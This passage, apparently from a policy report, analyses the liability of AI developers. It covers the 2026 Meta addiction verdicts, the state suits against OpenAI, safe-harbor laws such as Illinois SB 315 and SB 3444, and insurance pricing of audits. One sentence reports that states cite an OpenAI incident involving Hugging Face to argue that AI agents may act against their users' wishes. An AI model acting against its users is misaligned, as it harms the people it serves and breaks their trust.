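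A Los Angeles jury awarded $3 million to a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that their addictive design had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. The jury found Meta 70% responsible and YouTube's owner, Google, 30%. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, according to the University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026).

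EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) calls the verdict a finding of negligence, while Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* describes it as product liability for defective design and failure to warn. The two accounts may be compatible, since careless design and careless warnings can both amount to negligence.

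K.G.M.'s lawyer cited an internal Meta study called Project Myst. It allegedly found that children who had been through "adverse effects" were most likely to get addicted to Instagram, and that their parents could not stop it. The jury also heard about a YouTube memo that reportedly described "viewer addiction" as a goal, and about an Instagram employee who wrote that the company was staffed by "basically pushers". Only Project Myst resembles an audit record. Companies produce memos and careless messages whether or not they study their products, so doing no research would have removed only part of this evidence.

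The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and the companies challenged it again in July (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but EPIC counts more than 2,000 plaintiffs with related claims.

The New Mexico jury had reached its verdict a day earlier. The state accused Meta of telling the public that its platforms were safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own staff and outside experts, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). Jurors had to estimate how many users under 18 would have stayed off the platforms if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. They counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for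 each, a total of $375 million. After a second phase without a jury, the judge ruled in August that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm to young people's mental health.

New Mexico's nuisance statute requires that the defendant acted knowingly, and Meta's research helped establish that it had. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cite a 2019 document reporting that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers. Witnesses described a 2018 report showing that Meta knew autoplay and endless scrolling were "addictive-like". According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3% of teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

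Meta had also published regular reports on how much content broke its rules. The judge found that the reports did not adequately disclose the risks or correct Meta's misleading statements. They were hard to find, and an expert testified that they measured Meta's success at detecting problems, not how often teenagers encountered them. An AI developer could face the same criticism if it published its filters' pass rates while its internal data showed how often harmful answers still reached users.

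Some people expect companies to respond by studying their products less. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said the company's researchers had once worked with relative freedom but apparently no longer did. Experts quoted in the coverage warned that OpenAI and Anthropic face similar trade-offs. Yet stopping research may not help in court. Jurors saw a study suggesting that people who used Facebook less were less depressed and anxious, and learned that Meta had halted it.

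Lawyers who try to suppress damaging research can increase a company's legal risk. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams in Washington, D.C., ordered Meta to hand over four documents in which its researchers relayed advice from the company's lawyers. The lawyers had told them to "remove" findings about teenagers' vulnerability that government investigators could use, and to "block" or redesign research on mental health. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* assumed that the documents were privileged, and rejected the argument that Meta had waived the privilege by publicly denying that it buried research. But privilege does not protect advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct, and Williams found probable cause to believe that this advice furthered such misconduct. She did not decide whether Meta had done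 anything wrong. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Other judges may be more lenient. In January 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users, according to *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026). Business groups asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to reverse Williams. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. In July, the appeals court declined to intervene, holding that Williams had made no clear and indisputable error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

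### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have begun to use similar claims against an AI developer. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The ten-count consumer-protection suit also seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle child-safety claims by nearly all the other states and territories. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia then filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October.

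The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI claimed without basis that harmful products were safe. The states describe much of OpenAI's safety record as a façade, including its largely abandoned nonprofit status, its age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and a pledge, which they say it did not fulfil, to devote more computing power to safety research. They also cite warnings from whistleblowers and accuse the company of testing new models too little before release.

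The complaints also draw on OpenAI's disclosures, and a developer that publishes frank accounts of its failures should expect plaintiffs to quote them. The states cite the company's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to argue that AI agents may act against their users' wishes. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says OpenAI has admitted that it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

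OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls, and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states have yet to prove their allegations.

Some of the remedies the states want would require more outside checks. In September, Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Some of the October demands would restrict self-improving models unless someone can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a court agreed, avoiding audits would no longer be a sensible legal strategy for OpenAI.

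### When a safety promise becomes a false statement

Under the Federal Trade Commission's standard, which many state laws follow, a company deceives consumers if it says something likely to mislead a reasonable person about a matter that affects their choices. The FTC need not prove intent to deceive. It also treats a factual claim as an implied promise that the company had a reasonable basis for making it. This would apply to a statement like "This model passed our tests for self-harm risks," but "We care deeply about safety" is probably too vague to count as a factual claim.

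An audit can supply the reasonable basis for a safety claim. It can also prove that the company kept repeating a claim after learning it was false, which can expose the company to penalties in states that reserve them for knowing or wilful deception.

A second New Mexico case against Meta, mainly about privacy, shows how large those penalties can be. On 21 October 2026, Judge Francis Mathew ordered the company to pay $25 billion over 26 deceptive statements spanning more than 11 years. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that he found Facebook had kept making promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them. For example, Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified users of only two apps out of thousands. An auditor who compared the promise with the notices would have found the problem quickly.

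The jury counted about 43.9 million violations, which at $5,000 each came to almost $219.5 billion before Mathew reduced the total. Meta argued that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta's chief legal officer said the company was confident of winning on appeal. Even if Meta ends up paying less, a penalty for each violation can make a false promise to millions of users far more expensive than one injury.

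Federal enforcement over exaggerated AI claims has mostly involved smaller companies and less serious dangers. In 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%. It had earlier accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. Both companies settled and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. Some statutes also specifically forbid frontier developers from making false safety statements.

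Investors can also sue, but to prove securities fraud they generally have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, and that they lost money because of it. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collected a total of $400,000 in penalties from two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had overstated their use of AI.

The security claims in the SEC's case against SolarWinds are a closer parallel to a safety framework. The company's website described good password and access controls, but the SEC alleged that employees were writing to one another about serious weaknesses at the time. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the suit but let the fraud claim over the website proceed. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud.

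### What ignoring an audit costs

Some invented numbers show how much a developer's expected damages depend on what it does with an audit's findings. For the $500 million accident in the earlier negligence example, expected yearly damages are the yearly chance of an accident, multiplied by the chance that a court then finds the developer negligent, multiplied by $500 million.

| Developer's choice | Chance of accident | Chance of a negligence finding | Expected damages per year |
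|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 2% | 40% | $4 million |
| Audit, then repairs | 1.5% | 20% | $1.5 million |
| Audit, findings ignored | 2% | 70% | $7 million |

Auditing and making repairs saves the developer $2.5 million compared with no audit. Of this, $1 million comes from having fewer accidents (0.5% × 40% × $500 million), and $1.5 million comes from losing fewer lawsuits over the accidents that still happen (1.5% × 20% × $500 million). The $1.5 million is not a gain for society, because injured people receive that much less.

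The saving also has to cover the cost of the audit and repairs. If the audit costs $2 million, as before, the developer comes out ahead only if repairs cost less than $500,000. Suppose they cost $3 million. A developer that already has the findings should pay for the repairs, because they cut its expected damages by $5.5 million. But a developer that foresees this cost before ordering the audit will compare $6.5 million for the audit, repairs and remaining damages with $4 million for skipping the audit. It saves money by skipping it, even though the audit would have led it to fix the problem.

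A safety team may also be unsure whether management will act on what it finds. If q is the probability that it does, expected damages after an audit are

7 − 5.5q million dollars

They fall below $4 million only if q exceeds about 55%. Once the $2 million audit fee is included, q has to exceed 91%, even if the repairs are free. If a jury also awarded punitive damages equal to the compensation, as the Los Angeles jury did, the developer that ignored its audit would expect to pay $14 million.

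### Why staying ignorant is risky too

Supporters of audits can reply that 40% is too low for a developer that chose not to look for problems. Negligence law covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. Courts can also treat people who deliberately avoid learning an obvious fact as if they knew it. A developer that advertises a model as safe without testing it also has no reasonable basis for the claim.

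If courts treated the unaudited developer as harshly as the one that ignored its audit findings, the unaudited developer would also expect to pay $7 million. An audit followed by repairs would then reduce that expected payment by $5.5 million, enough to cover the $2 million audit and the $3 million repairs.

Ignorance still offers companies some legal protection. Without documents, plaintiffs find it harder to prove the conscious disregard that punitive damages and claims against directors usually require. It can also be hard to prove what a frontier developer should have known. Doctors had published research on asbestos for decades before *Borel*, but a developer may be the only party able to test a new model before its release. This protection weakens after release, as users complain and outside researchers run their own tests.

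### Would protecting audit records help?

American states have tried to encourage self-auditing by protecting companies' environmental audits. Oregon passed the first such law in 1993, and more than 20 states followed. Some of these laws create a privilege that keeps voluntary audits out of court, others grant immunity from penalties for violations that a company finds, reports and corrects, and many do both.

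There is little evidence that the secrecy increased auditing. A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that plants in states with these laws audited more than plants elsewhere. Many companies already had a reason to audit. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, over 90% of the companies that audited said one purpose was to find and correct violations before government inspectors did.

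Immunity has a better record. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) studied a federal programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Plants were more likely to report if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. The study measured reporting rather than auditing, but it suggests companies respond to lower penalties when they also fear getting caught.

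AI developers differ from factories in ways that could change the result in either direction. A factory usually knows its legal pollution limits and expects inspectors to visit, while a developer has few numerical limits to meet and may have less reason to audit on its own. A developer could also fear private lawsuits more than regulators' fines, which might lead it to value secrecy more than factories did. But a privilege for AI audits would deny evidence to injured people, who often have no other way to learn what the developer knew.

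## Laws that offer legal protection in return for safety governance

A legislature that wants more audits can reduce developers' liability while leaving the audit records open to plaintiffs. Under a safe harbor, a company that meets stated conditions is protected from some liability.

These laws vary in what the company must do and who checks compliance. Some require only a published safety document, which costs the developer little, while others require an audit. A private auditor or a government agency may check compliance, or there may be no check until someone sues.

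The protection also varies in strength. Suppose a family sues over a death linked to a certified model, and has an email in which an engineer warned of the danger. If the certificate gives the developer immunity, the judge dismisses the case despite the email. If it creates an affirmative defence, the developer must prove that it met the law's conditions, and wins if it does. If it creates only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the family can use the email to show that the developer was careless.

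Each law also covers only certain harms. Immunity for mass-casualty attacks, for example, would not help OpenAI in the ChatGPT suicide cases. The table compares the main American laws and bills as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | What the company must do | Who checks | What it gets | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Stalled since May 2026 | Publish a safety protocol and a report on each model | No outsider | Immunity, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
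| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit | Independent auditor | No protection from injury suits | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework | Attorney general | No protection from injury suits | As in SB 315 |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Attorney general | No protection from injury suits | As in SB 315 |
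| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria for auditors due by 2028 | Nothing, since audits are voluntary | State-designated private organisation | A court may consider the audit as evidence | Any harm from an AI system |
| Texas HB 149 | In force | Find its own violation, for example by internal review under a recognised risk framework | The company itself | Defence against state penalties | Listed abuses, such as building AI to encourage self-harm |
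| Colorado SB 26-189 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Document the system and notify people it affects | Attorney general | Usually 60 days to fix a violation | Automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters |
| Federal RISE Act | Not enacted | Publish a model's specification and known limits | No outsider | Immunity, unless it acted recklessly or worse | Errors made when professionals use AI to serve clients |

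### Immunity in return for published reports

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, was the most generous of the state proposals. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly if it published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a report summarising its risk assessments. The harms had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

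The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol had to state "whether and how" the developer would use outside assessors, so a developer could comply by writing that it would use none. The protocol also had to give an "illustrative summary" of what the developer might do if a model crossed a danger threshold, but the bill did not set that threshold. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

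The threshold for protection would have produced strange results. If a model helped a terrorist kill 99 people and seriously injure nobody else, all 99 families could sue the developer, but if a hundredth person died, no family could win without proving that the developer acted recklessly or intentionally.

OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic came out against it in April 2026. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) quotes Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, calling the immunity a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Munis also quotes two law professors who study AI liability. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection for so little. Anat Lior pointed out that the law typically holds companies liable for harm from highly dangerous activities, whether or not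 they were at fault.

OpenAI changed its position in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield. She said it had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported her saying that OpenAI had been silent on the shield and that some people took this for an endorsement. The bill's sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

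This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 required developers to publish only if they wanted immunity, so without the immunity almost nothing in the bill would have bound anyone. OpenAI did have a longer-standing interest in aligning state rules with federal and European ones. In Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, it asked California's governor to accept commitments made under European or federal schemes as compliance with state law. SB 3444 contained a similar provision, but the developer's reward was again immunity.

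The bill never got out of committee. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. It will lapse in January 2027, when the current legislature's term ends, unless lawmakers revive it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), which the Senate had also received, would instead let injured people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

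### Compulsory audits without a shield

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires audits and offers no protection from injury suits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

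From January 2028, such a developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text of SB 315, entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

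The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer could set a lax threshold, comply with it and pass.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer commits a violation if it breaks its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. These penalties are small for companies of this size. In the month Anthropic endorsed the bill, Transformer reported that investors were about to value the company at $900 billion.

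SB 315 creates no private right to sue, but it preserves every existing right and remedy, so an injured person can still bring a negligence or product liability claim. The act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, but it does not create a privilege against discovery. A plaintiff could therefore subpoena a report that lists the developer's deviations from its own safety rules. This adds to the legal exposure that makes some companies reluctant to order audits, but large developers can no longer avoid that exposure by choosing not to be audited.

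California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act use almost the same definitions and also require published frameworks, but neither requires an audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California, while New York's penalties match those in Illinois.

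New York's legislators dropped proposed audit requirements after the industry objected, according to Transformer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that California's legislators also removed audit requirements from SB 53 and three other bills. It quotes trade groups that called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and wanted accredited auditors with clear standards first. Their objection has some merit. Latham & Watkins expect few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

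Lawyers also use "safe harbor" for a provision in all three laws that lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard. This spares the developer duplicate paperwork but does not reduce what it owes an injured person. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

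### Private verification organisations

Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, proposes a voluntary system. A state would approve private independent verification organisations staffed by technical experts, and developers could ask one to check their AI. Supporters expect private experts to revise their tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Because developers can decline, the proposal needs some reward to attract them.

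Fathom sponsored California's SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the first version as giving civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a state-approved private body had certified. The bill's wording made certification an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, though sympathetic, warned legislators to be careful about who certifies that companies are making a good-faith effort.

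The next version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. Legislators later dropped the presumption too. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under the version that became law on 9 September 2026, an audit following an approved standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Developers do not have to hire a verification organisation, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make them liable.

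A California court could probably have considered such an audit without the new clause, since judges already treat compliance with a standard as evidence of care. The clause makes it harder for a plaintiff to exclude the audit, but it does not require the court to count the audit in the developer's favor, and a report full of failed tests would be just as relevant.

The legal protection is also some way off. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verification organisations. These organisations will have to manage conflicts of interest and may not accept fees that depend on their findings. In May 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot programme. Fathom says experts in the programme will assess whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state.

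### Texas kept a defence and Colorado dropped one

Texas enacted its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, HB 149, in 2025. It forbids a short list of deliberate abuses, including developing an AI system to incite self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through adversarial testing or user feedback, even if it follows no framework.

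Texas does not require an outsider to confirm that the company follows the framework. The defence applies only to actions by the state's attorney general, so a company could not use it against a family suing for negligence. The law rewards companies for finding their own mistakes, but only by sparing them a state penalty of $10,000 to $200,000 per violation.

Colorado's 2024 AI law went further, requiring companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems and presuming they had done so if they complied with its rules. A company that found and fixed a violation while following the NIST framework or ISO 42001 had an affirmative defence.

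Colorado's law never took effect. In May 2026, the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which removed the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk management programmes and the annual impact assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). Following the NIST framework is no longer a codified defence in the state, according to the compliance company GLACIS (2026). Companies lost little, because the duty they would have needed the defence for is gone too.

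Under the new law, courts divide responsibility for discriminatory decisions between the developer and the business using its system, according to each one's share of fault. The developer is not liable if the business uses the system for a purpose the developer did not market it for. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it.

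### Federal proposals

Congress has not enacted a safe harbor for AI developers, and members have proposed bills both to limit and to expand developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from liability when a doctor, lawyer or other professional relies on their AI and a client is harmed. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the model's specification and tell professionals about its known limits. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the same year, would instead treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

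A third proposal would give developers a moratorium on state AI laws in return for mandatory transparency. Representative Jay Obernolte was offering this exchange in May 2026. Hashim argued in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that the offer was no longer tenable once Illinois legislators had voted for compulsory audits.

In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that did include audits. According to the California committee, a federal centre would license verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. Unlike the Illinois auditors, these organisations would assess whether a developer's framework was adequate as well as whether it complied with the law. The centre could refer problems to the attorney general and suspend an organisation that broke the rules.

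### What older schemes achieved

Since 1991, federal judges have been able to impose lower fines on convicted organisations that have effective compliance programmes. Judges multiply a base fine by an amount that depends on the organisation's culpability score. A company starts with five points, which gives a range of 1 to 2 times the base fine. An effective compliance programme removes three points, which lowers the range to 0.4 to 0.8 times. With a base fine of $10 million, the range would fall from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

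Hardly any company has received this credit. The US Sentencing Commission reported in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines: Thirty Years of Innovation and Influence* (2022) that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since fiscal year 1992 had received it. Nearly 90% of those sentenced had no compliance programme.

These figures show that convicted organisations rarely get credit for their compliance programmes. An AI developer would face the same difficulty after a fatal accident, when it would have to persuade a court that its safety programme was good even though someone died. The figures do not prove that compliance programmes are worthless, because they leave out any company whose programme prevented a crime, or persuaded prosecutors to drop the case or settle it without a conviction. About 70% of the convicted organisations also had fewer than 50 employees, so they are poor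 stand-ins for OpenAI or Google.

Ohio's cybersecurity law is closer to the AI proposals. Since 2018, a business sued in tort over a data breach has had an affirmative defence if it maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The business has to prove this, and the defence does not cover claims for breach of contract. Utah and Iowa passed similar laws. Connecticut's version protects businesses only from punitive damages. Florida's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024, partly out of concern that consumers would have inadequate recourse after a breach.

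Few published rulings apply these defences, so nobody can say with confidence how much money they save. There is also little direct evidence on whether they prevent breaches. Many states similarly reward a precaution by excusing companies from notifying customers of a breach if the stolen data was encrypted. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) compared American hospitals and found that those with encryption software reported no fewer data losses than those without it, and more losses from insider fraud and missing equipment. Hospitals that expected trouble may have been quicker to buy the software, but the result is also consistent with staff growing careless once they had it. Legislatures therefore can't assume that rewarding one visible precaution will reduce harm.

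Medicine has the best evidence on how such protection works in court. In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in four specialties defend themselves against malpractice claims by proving that they had followed official guidelines. Patients could not use the guidelines against the doctors. Most eligible doctors signed up, but they reportedly raised the defence only once.

In *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety, Not Reduce Liability Claims Paid by Physicians* (2014), Kachalia, Little and colleagues reviewed 266 closed malpractice claims from Oregon to see how the outcomes would have changed if following a guideline had protected the doctor. The rule would have turned a payment into a win for the doctor in about 1% of the claims. It changes the outcome only if a guideline covers the treatment, the doctor followed it and the patient would otherwise have been paid, and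 these conditions seldom occur together. The researchers thought the rule might do more good by encouraging doctors to follow guidelines and so avoid injuring patients.

Without the protection that Maine gave its doctors, a guideline can do a defendant more harm than good. *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams et al., 1995) examined 259 claims and found that guidelines played a part in 17. Lawyers used them against the doctor in 12 cases and to defend the doctor in four. A safety framework could easily hurt an AI developer in the same way, because a plaintiff can cite every commitment the developer broke.

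Doctors respond to legal standards. Some American states used to judge malpractice by local custom and later switched to a national standard. Frakes, in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013), estimated that the switch closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a state's treatment rates and the national average. Patients' health did not measurably change. The study supports the claim that a clear legal standard spreads a practice, but that helps only if the practice is good. Medical guidelines often rest on clinical trials, while a frontier AI developer's safety thresholds may rest on a few months of testing and its staff's judgement.

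### What a shield would change

Supporters of safe harbors want developers to know before they release a model whether their precautions are legally sufficient. Otherwise, a jury may decide years later that the developer should have run a different test, and juries in other states may disagree. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, licensed and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. This protection is narrower than that in the first version of SB 813, because a developer would still be liable when its model harms a person using it as intended.

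A safe harbor could also persuade more developers to look for problems. In the earlier example of a $500 million accident, an audit paid off for the developer only if repairs cost less than $500,000. If auditing and repairing brought immunity, the developer would save the whole $4 million a year it expected to pay in damages. After the $2 million audit fee, it would come out ahead as long as repairs cost less than $2 million. Not every developer with this incentive should join, however, because the audit and repairs prevent only $2.5 million of harm a year. If repairs cost more than $500,000, the audit and repairs cost society more than they save.

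Victims would be worse off. Without an audit, expected harm is $10 million a year and courts award victims $4 million, leaving them to bear $6 million. With an audit, repairs and immunity, there are fewer accidents and expected harm falls to $7.5 million, but victims bear all of it.

A shield with weak conditions is much worse. Suppose the developer gets immunity for publishing a safety document that costs $100,000. The developer saves $4 million a year in expected damages, but the chance of an accident stays at 2% and victims bear the full $10 million a year in expected harm. An audit can no longer reduce what the developer pays in court, so the law has removed one reason to buy an audit. SB 3444 would have come close to this for the largest accidents, because a developer could lose its immunity through recklessness but not through ordinary carelessness.

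A presumption of reasonable care does less damage than immunity, because victims with good evidence can still win and the developer still has a reason to fix problems that would show up in its records. But the developer gets less certainty, because it may have to go through discovery and a trial to find out whether the presumption holds. Legislators can't give developers complete certainty without turning away some people with sound claims.

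SB 3444's protection began at $1 billion in property damage, a sum that the largest developers could pay, so liability for damage of that size would still deter them and compensate victims. Supporters of immunity for catastrophes can argue that liability does little at that scale because a company can lose no more than it owns, and the threat of a $10 trillion judgment deters it no more than the threat of bankruptcy. But this argument applies only to damage greater than a developer could pay for.

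Legislators also may not need to offer a liability shield to get audits. The two developers that endorsed SB 315 accepted compulsory audits without one. They may have found this easy because the penalties are low, the audits do not start until 2028 and large rivals must comply too. The law does not cover smaller developers, and a voluntary safe harbor might still attract some of them. For the largest companies, however, a mandate secures the audits that the shield was meant to encourage, and injured people keep their legal claims.

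Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the maker of an anti-terrorism technology can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review it before an attack happens. If the department approves the technology, the law caps the maker's liability for a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. Courts have hardly tested the law, but its conditions are far stricter than those in SB 3444, because a government agency examines the product and the maker must have insurance that can pay victims. A similar law for frontier AI would work only if insurers were willing to sell that cover.

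## Whether insurers charge less for audited governance

Insurers must price a company's liability exposure before any court has ruled on it, and they lose money if the price is too low, so insurance is a good test of the liability argument. If audited governance reduces the damages a developer can expect to pay, and insurers can see that it does, they should charge audited developers less or sell them more cover. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes the hope that insurers will tie premiums to safety standards and certification, giving developers a financial reason to work on safety.

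As of early December 2026, no public figures show that an audited AI company pays less for insurance than a similar unaudited one. Some vendors of governance software and certificates advertise percentage discounts on insurance, but these numbers are not useful evidence without the premiums and claims behind them. Better evidence comes from which AI risks insurers agree to cover, what they require before covering them, and how they have treated companies with good cybersecurity.

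### How a premium is built

A premium has to cover the claims the insurer expects to pay, a return on the capital it sets aside in case claims are worse than expected, and its running costs. If running costs take a fixed share of each premium, then

premium = (expected claims + cost of capital) ÷ (1 − share for running costs)

Suppose the developer facing a possible $500 million accident buys a policy that pays up to $50 million. On the earlier figures, the insurer's yearly chance of paying the full amount is 0.8% without an audit (2% × 40%) and 0.3% with an audit and repairs (1.5% × 20%). The insurer sets aside $10 million of capital, wants to earn 10% a year on it, and spends 30% of its premiums on staff, commissions and other costs.

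| | No audit | Audit and repairs | Audit, repairs and less capital set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $400,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of capital | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Premium | $2,000,000 | $1,640,000 | $1,070,000 |

If the insurer gives full credit for the audit and repairs, the premium falls by about $360,000, far less than the $2 million audit fee. The developer saves more on damages above the policy limit, which it must pay itself. Those expected damages fall from $3.6 million to $1.35 million a year. The two savings total about $2.6 million, which leaves about $600,000 for repairs after the audit fee.

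If the insurer ignores the audit, the developer saves only $2.25 million and can afford $250,000 of repairs, compared with $500,000 if it had no insurance. When insurers ignore safety, the developer therefore has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Insurers could charge less for audited governance because audited customers have fewer accidents or because they win more lawsuits, so a discount would not prove that audits make models safer.

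### What an insurer needs before it gives a discount

The insurer could offer the discount in the table only if it knew that audits cut the chance of a payout from 0.8% to 0.3%. Establishing that from claims alone, at the usual level of statistical confidence, would take about 3,400 years of records from audited developers and as many from unaudited ones. With five developers in each group, collecting those records would take nearly 700 years. A car insurer can collect 3,400 years of driving records from 3,400 customers in one year.

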